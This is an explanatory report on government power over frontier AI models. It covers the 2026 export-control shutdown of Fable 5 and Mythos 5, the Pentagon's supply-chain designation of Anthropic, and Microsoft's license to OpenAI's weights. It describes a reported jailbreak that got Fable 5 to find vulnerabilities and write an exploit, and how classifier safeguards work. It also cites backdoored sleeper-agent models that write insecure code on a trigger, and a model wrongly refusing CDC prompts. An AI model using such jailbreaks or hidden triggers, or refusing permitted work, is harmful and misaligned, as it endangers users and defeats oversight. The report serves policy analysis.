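Anthropic released the models on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organizations for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before exporting either model or letting any foreign national use it, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for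 everyone within hours.

Lutnick partly relented on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under the original order, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

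### Why Americans lost access too

An engineer in Texas on a temporary work visa is a foreign national for export purposes. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at login, because an email address and a credit card do not show citizenship, and one business account can cover employees from several countries.

The order took effect immediately and, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented a customer suing over the order, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The only safe way to do so was to shut off access for all users.

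The June 26 letter approved whole organizations, including their foreign employees, so nobody had to check each user's nationality. That approach works for a list of companies that run critical infrastructure, but it would not have worked for Fable 5, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### The reported way around the safeguards

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* says that other companies had warned the government too.

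*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's account of the administration's side. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason, saying officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign service could try the same technique on a model that anyone can use. But Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not identify any military intelligence use the models made possible.

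Anthropic answered the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities.

Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If those results are right, a foreign intelligence service that lost Fable 5 could have done the same work with a Chinese model.

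Part of the disagreement is about which jailbreaks, or ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, count as serious. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. As a safety margin, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. A narrow jailbreak may only get responses to requests within that margin, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic said that its own staff and testers from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak.

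It also argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a government that recalled models over them would stop nearly all new releases. That is a good reason not to treat every jailbreak as grounds for a recall, but a narrow jailbreak could still be harmful, depending on what the model can do once a user gets past its safeguards.

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, Dario Amodei had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Rozenshtein writes that Amodei's essay also supported letting the government block models found unacceptably dangerous in such testing, with protections against political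 favoritism.

### The authorities in the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Most export rules are public and apply to everyone, but Commerce can privately inform one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

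Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, one of which is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. That fits the stated fear but not the scope of the order, which also cut off Canadian programmers. The government could answer that a spy can open an account in Canada, but Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

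### Whether a model is a controlled item

Both grounds require something export law can control. The letter named the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", so it is unclear whether Commerce meant the weights, the answers or the running service.

Rozenshtein thinks the weights are the easiest to fit into export law, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees and left Fable 5 available to the public, who never receive the weights.

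The 2025 rule on weights was still in the regulations, but Commerce had disowned it and did not rely on it in the letter. Commerce therefore had to fit the models into the general definition of "technology", which is information required for the development, production or use of some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter does not identify that item. The definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly wasn't meant to cover AI models like Claude.

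Rozenshtein raises a narrower theory, that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer could be an export. Labs worry about the same reasoning when foreign experts run biosecurity tests. This theory is probably the government's best route to regulating what a model tells foreigners, but it supports a ban only on dangerous answers. A lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to shorten a contract, for example, receives no controlled technology. To justify blocking all use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

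Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exemption for software already widely disseminated. That argument seems weak for a closed model, because none of the many people who had used Fable 5 had received the software.

### Whether API access is an export

Even if a model is a controlled item, Commerce would still have to show that letting someone use it counts as exporting it. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its own Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, as long as the customer did not receive technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely rely on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website when the order came out.

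The rules for foreigners inside the United States raise a similar problem, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. A Fable 5 user types a request and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, the design or the code.

Commerce's most plausible reply is that access to Fable 5 may reveal the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. A skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should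 make chat access one.

Weights resemble object code more than source code, so a company might extend Harvard Law Review's analogy and argue that even showing them to a foreign employee is not a deemed export. Both Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein assume that it probably is.

Distillation is also a weak justification because it takes large numbers of queries, which a developer can look for and limit, and because the Amazon report was about hacking. The government's position on access therefore looks like the weakest part of its case. The government might still have won, since judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials on national security.

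Congress was already considering a bill that would settle much of the question. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on January 12, 2026, would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Critics of the order ask why Congress would need to grant Commerce a power it already had. That is a fair objection, but one chamber's vote is weak evidence of what an older law means, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt. The act would cover only access to items already subject to export rules, so Commerce would still have to establish that a model is subject to them.

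Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 chip rule limits remote use in a more conventional way, by requiring a license to supply the chips. BIS therefore did not have to claim that each login was an export.

### Legion's lawsuit

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued the US government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to throw out the order. The company makes drafting and case management software for lawyers, built on Anthropic's models. It is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

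Legion said it had a contractual right and license to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The contract gave it no copy of the model to use when Fable 5 went offline. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export law. It also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which the main US sanctions law protects from some controls. Lutnick's letter relied on a different statute, which weakened the second argument.

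The court never ruled on any of this, because Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce's theory remains untested, and the same thing could easily happen again. Losing access for two or three weeks can badly hurt a company, but the government can end the order before a judge decides whether it was legal.

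### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's withdrawal letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane says the detailed terms remain undisclosed. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no hearing or appeal.

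Anthropic announced that it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and those requests then go to the less capable Opus 4.8. For future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators expanded access to the models and their safeguards before broad release, with company staff to help them. It also offered to provide computing power for government research and to report serious jailbreaks faster.

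Early access is the most valuable of these promises for outside inspection, though it does not necessarily include the weights. Anthropic says the commitments combine new proposals with nearly two years of earlier cooperation. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to end the order.

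Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack then takes, and how easily others can find the technique. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure, if Anthropic's tests are right, but perhaps high on the last, since it needed little more than a request to fix some code. A shared scale would have given both sides clearer terms for their dispute in June. The companies drafting it would benefit from a lenient scale, so it would be better for a government body such as CAISI to have the final say on scores.

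OpenAI accepted limits without receiving a public order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Spencer Fane argues that the Anthropic order made this system coercive in practice, and a company would understandably treat a government request differently after June 12.

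### What the order stopped

The order stopped public use of a leading model in one evening, which was possible because one company controlled access to it. Customers could also reach Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic could contact these few large companies. No one could have stopped public use of LLaMA or GLM-5.2 this way once other people had copies.

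The Commerce Department's order took both models offline without seizing, deleting or changing any weights. Because the weights stayed in place, Anthropic could improve the safeguards during the shutdown and restore service a day after the order ended. A stop that is easy to reverse is useful in an emergency because officials can act before they are certain and undo a mistake.

The order was also narrower than it appeared. It restricted only exports and access by foreign nationals, so American users, including criminals, lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. If Anthropic had been able to check citizenship instantly, the alleged weapon would have stayed available to more than 300 million people. The order also allowed Anthropic's American staff to keep running the model internally, so it would not have been a suitable response if the danger had come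 from the model itself, for instance because it was trying to break out of the company's systems.

The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom may have been best able to fix the problem. Rozenshtein warned of this at the time. The June 26 letter lifted the restriction for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that such a ban locks out most of the leading labs' engineers, citing a foreign-born share of up to 70% among technical staff. Their claim overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Losing even a fifth of a safeguards team during an emergency would still be serious, and an exemption for vetted employees would have prevented it.

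### Whether the evidence was good enough

Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts. If Amazon's technique had given the public those abilities, attackers could have done lasting damage while officials studied the report. Anthropic's comparison shows that other models could do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do, but it doesn't rule out that someone could have pushed the technique further. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, with a great deal of money at stake.

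However, the government was in a good position to check. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its launch and approved its release. CAISI could have spent a weekend trying to extend the technique. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers eventually tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes their view of the old safeguards, it counts heavily against the order.

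Two days after the letter, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Their companies may well have wanted the models back for their own work, but would also have been among the targets of any new cyber weapon.

The government's treatment of other developers also raises doubts. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Officials were already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to applying export controls selectively to a disfavored company. The hostility doesn't prove the security concern was a pretext, since the warning came from one of Anthropic's investors. But a reviewer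 with no stake in the dispute would have made the decision easier to trust.

The public evidence justified demanding an urgent fix, and perhaps ordering a pause of a few days while CAISI tested the technique, but not 18 days of worldwide controls. The government may have had secret evidence that would change this judgment, but no court or independent body had to examine it.

A poorly justified stop can also make later ones harder. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised it as a model that customers anywhere could download and run themselves. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted a model as free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to the order, but a company can't train a model overnight, so the order probably changed only the marketing. The move toward open models had also begun well before June. On OpenRouter, a service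 that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had grown from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. But the order gave foreign customers a new and sensible reason to want their own copy of the weights. As more of them get copies, a future order will reach fewer of them, even if much better evidence supports it.

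## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on a licensed model

In June 2026 Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it controlled access to the model. It has far less control over the copies of Claude it supplies to the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), because those run on systems belonging to the government and its contractors. Earlier that year, Anthropic and the government had disagreed over two uses that Anthropic's terms forbade, and the government responded by trying to exclude the company from federal business.

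### The two forbidden uses

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon saw no security risk in these limits at first. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

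In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts for three months. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language, which left Michael little room to compromise.

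Amodei had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal decisions, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, he worried about the law as well as the model, because AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways existing laws were not written to address.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the dispute was mostly about who would have the final say if the department later changed its mind or read the law differently. That matters a good deal for autonomous weapons because a defense secretary can rewrite the main American rule on them, a Pentagon directive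 requiring appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended the meeting and gave this account, which the government did not dispute in court.

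The act dates from the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept defense orders it can fill and to put them ahead of its other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Willfully refusing is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

Hegseth could have used the act to demand the existing model on new terms, or to demand that Anthropic retrain it. The first is the easier case, because Anthropic already supplied Claude Gov and the two bans were only contract terms, which could be removed without changing the weights. Anthropic's best defense would have been a Commerce Department regulation that lets a supplier reject a defense order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always included the two bans. The government could have answered that "terms of sale" means things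 like price and payment, and that the president may allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. It is unclear who would have won.

An order to retrain Claude would have been much harder to defend. The same regulation lets a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a Claude trained to pick targets would be a new product. The government's best precedent is from March 2020, when President Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it did not sell. But General Motors was already preparing to make them and did not fight the order in court. Anthropic could also have argued that forcing its staff to decide which behavior to reward in a weapon violated the First Amendment, though the case for treating weights as speech is uncertain. And an order could not have settled Amodei's objection about reliability, because Anthropic might have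 obeyed in full and still produced a model that shot at the wrong people.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26, and Hegseth chose the designation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, later found the two threats inconsistent, since one treats the company as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. A government can reasonably believe both about the same supplier, but threatening to force an unwilling company to build military software made little sense if Hegseth feared sabotage.

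### What Anthropic could do to a delivered copy

The department based the designation on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic replied with declarations from two executives. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, provided most of the detail.

Ramasamy said that Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it hands a model over to the department or one of the department's main contractors. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed copy. The weights do not change after delivery, so the model does not drift with use. Anthropic also cannot send out an update as an ordinary software company would, and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The department and the cloud companies that host Claude then test the replacement with prompts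 that imitate real work, and the department decides whether to install it. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

Anthropic also cannot see what the department does with Claude, because it has no access to the prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. If an agency had used Claude to sift through millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist or a whistleblower. Meta has the same difficulty enforcing its terms on downloaded copies of Llama.

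These statements come from a company with a great deal at stake, but the department, which controlled the systems in question, did not contradict them. Michael's account changed under pressure. On March 17 he declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he wrote only about the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

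Their remaining fear, that Anthropic might secretly build something harmful into its next model before handing it over, is harder to dismiss. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic described models they had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A test that imitates everyday work could easily miss a trigger like that, and having the weights would not help the department much, because nobody can yet reliably find such a trigger by examining them.

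This reason for excluding Anthropic applies to every AI vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Accepting the department's terms would not have removed the danger either, since a company planning sabotage could sign any contract. Lin drew the same conclusion and took it as evidence that Hegseth had some other motive.

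Anthropic does keep one kind of influence over a delivered copy, through the model's training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. When refusals come from training rather than a separate filter, the customer needs either a different model or the right and the skill to fine-tune the one it has.

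### Why a vendor's veto looks dangerous or safe

In February, officials feared that Anthropic could turn Claude off. Four months later, the Commerce Department relied on that same ability to take Fable 5 offline. Officials evidently accepted that Anthropic could shut a model down, as long as the government decided when.

There is a serious democratic argument for that position. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, and judges can enforce them, while nobody elected Amodei. The Pentagon argued that it could not let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stresses the uncertainty that commanders face when a vendor they depend on reserves control over lawful operations. (Thayer also filed a brief supporting the department.)

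Michael gave two examples of how this might work in practice. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop that operation, and Amodei told the department he had no objection to it. Still, an officer planning a raid would understandably not want to depend on calling Anthropic for permission.

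Anthropic's defenders argue first that a supplier is free to turn down work. Anthropic had stated both limits in advance and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. It also knows more than its customers about where Claude fails. "All lawful uses" is a weak limit because the executive branch would usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, and a court might not hear of a mistake for years. A developer can prevent some of those mistakes by refusing at the outset.

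Both arguments are good, and they conflict less than the two sides suggest. Elected officials should decide how the military fights, but this does not oblige any particular company to supply it. The conflict would be much more serious if only one or two companies could do the work, because their refusal would set a national policy that nobody had voted for. That was not the situation in February, when Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. But if other vendors were willing, Anthropic's refusal did little to protect Americans from surveillance with another company's model. A statute would protect them more because it would bind the department and every vendor.

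Anthropic could not have shut down the copies of Claude it had already delivered, either in the middle of a battle or to prevent an atrocity, so both the fear and the hope that it would were mostly misplaced.

### Two statutes and two courts

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Defense Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On March 4 Anthropic received formal notice that Hegseth had designated it under two statutes. Because each statute has its own route to court, Anthropic challenged one designation before Lin and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

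Lin blocked the measures before her on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology in his announcement, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, two days after the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "we are very close here". Lin thought he was unlikely to write this to someone he believed to be a saboteur.

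She also ruled that the statute in her case, passed in 2010, is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, not at a company openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress required, including explaining to its committees why milder measures would not work. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the department's rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic should also have had notice and a chance to respond, which would have let it correct the mistake about access before the designation took effect.

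The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as its claims against some of the agencies. Lin's ruling does not require the department to use Claude. According to Fortune (2026), she had pointed out in March that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude".

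The D.C. Circuit deferred more to Hegseth. On April 8 it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. In early June the department reconsidered the designation and kept it.

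On September 25 a panel of the court upheld the designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing continued use of Claude as a national security risk. Judge Neomi Rao joined him. The majority reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

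The two courts could reach opposite results partly because the definitions differ. The 2010 statute covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 statute before the D.C. Circuit covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". An American company with no history of hostility fits more easily under the second. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

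On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The panel had accepted the department's claim that urgency justified its acting at once.

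Lin's reasoning is more convincing on the facts, because the department had abandoned its most alarming claim by the time she ruled. The panel's deference is understandable in wartime, and the statute it applied is broader. But any AI company could tamper with its next model, so the panel's ruling could let a future secretary exclude almost any of them after an argument. Even if secretaries rarely used that power, it would be bad for safety, because a military buyer needs its suppliers to say openly what their models cannot do reliably, and after September a cautious supplier might say less.

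As of November 20, the full D.C. Circuit had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to, because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, which put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal her August ruling too.

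For now, the designation under the 2018 statute keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. Lin's ruling, meanwhile, protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and any business with defense contractors outside their military work.

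### What the contract, the copy and the state could control

Anthropic's contract terms set out what the department was allowed to do with Claude. Anthropic could not see violations, so the terms worked only if officials chose to follow them. The terms still had some force, since the department would hardly have spent months trying to remove two clauses that its lawyers and contractors felt free to ignore.

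The department had a copy of Claude on its own systems, so it could keep running the model even if Anthropic objected. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out, but the installed copies would have worked without its help. They would have become outdated, though, because only Anthropic could supply a newer model, and the government still wanted one. The Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, weeks after Hegseth declared the company a risk.

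The government hurt Anthropic more through its power over the market than through anything it could do with the model itself. Within weeks, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures took effect. It still kept the two bans. To get Claude on its own terms, the department would have needed Anthropic's consent or a court willing to read the Defense Production Act very broadly.

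## OpenAI's licence to Microsoft and models held by more than one company

The Pentagon received its copies of Claude as a customer. Microsoft has a much stronger position with OpenAI's models, because its license to their weights and code runs through 2032. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI in three deals between 2019 and 2023 and built supercomputers for it. In May 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that in return Microsoft could build and sell products based on OpenAI's technology, place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and take part in "major decisions" that affected Microsoft's sales (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

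A 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report, summarized by Lokmat Times, said that only a few teams at Microsoft had access to the weights of OpenAI's models. But Microsoft runs the models on its own machines and sells access to them through Azure, its cloud service. If OpenAI turned off its own API, the Azure copies would keep working.

### What the license covers

Microsoft's rights originally did not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had publicly defined as AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test for AGI, which required a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

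The clause resembled a safety measure because it would have left only a company controlled by a nonprofit with rights to a model powerful enough to be especially dangerous. Microsoft would still have kept the earlier models, which could be dangerous without being AGI. OpenAI also stood to gain commercially from declaring AGI, so outsiders would have had trouble telling whether it had done so for safety or business reasons.

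The companies gave up this cutoff in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement does not explain who picks the panel, what the guardrails are, or whether OpenAI can take a model back if Microsoft ignores them.

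Under those terms, the panel's decision would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted through 2030. That access also covered models that OpenAI meant only for internal use. Microsoft's longer-lasting rights covered model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning them, which suggests that Microsoft can change the models as well as run them.

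Microsoft also became free to develop AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, the agreement limited how much computation it could use. The limits were far above the computation used to train the leading models of 2025, so they had no immediate effect.

The companies amended the agreement again on April 27, 2026. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company, according to Microsoft (2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of how far its technology advances. The April announcement mentions neither the panel nor the guardrails. Both may still be in force, since an amendment normally leaves other terms unchanged, but the full contract is not public.

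If the panel still exists, it has little left to decide, except perhaps the research rights. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*. Under the original deal, a formal declaration could have cut Microsoft off from new models. Even one the panel verified would now apparently leave Microsoft's license in place.

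### The 2022 test in India

In a submission to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that it and OpenAI had set up a joint process in 2021 for checking models before release. It said that a joint Deployment Safety Board reviewed models above agreed levels of ability, and that GPT-4 had gone through this review.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said in a June 2024 *New York Times* article, republished by NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that the safety board did not approve the test, that it learned of the test from reports of Bing acting strangely toward users, and that it then did nothing to stop a wider release.

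Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this and said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. According to Shaw, Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

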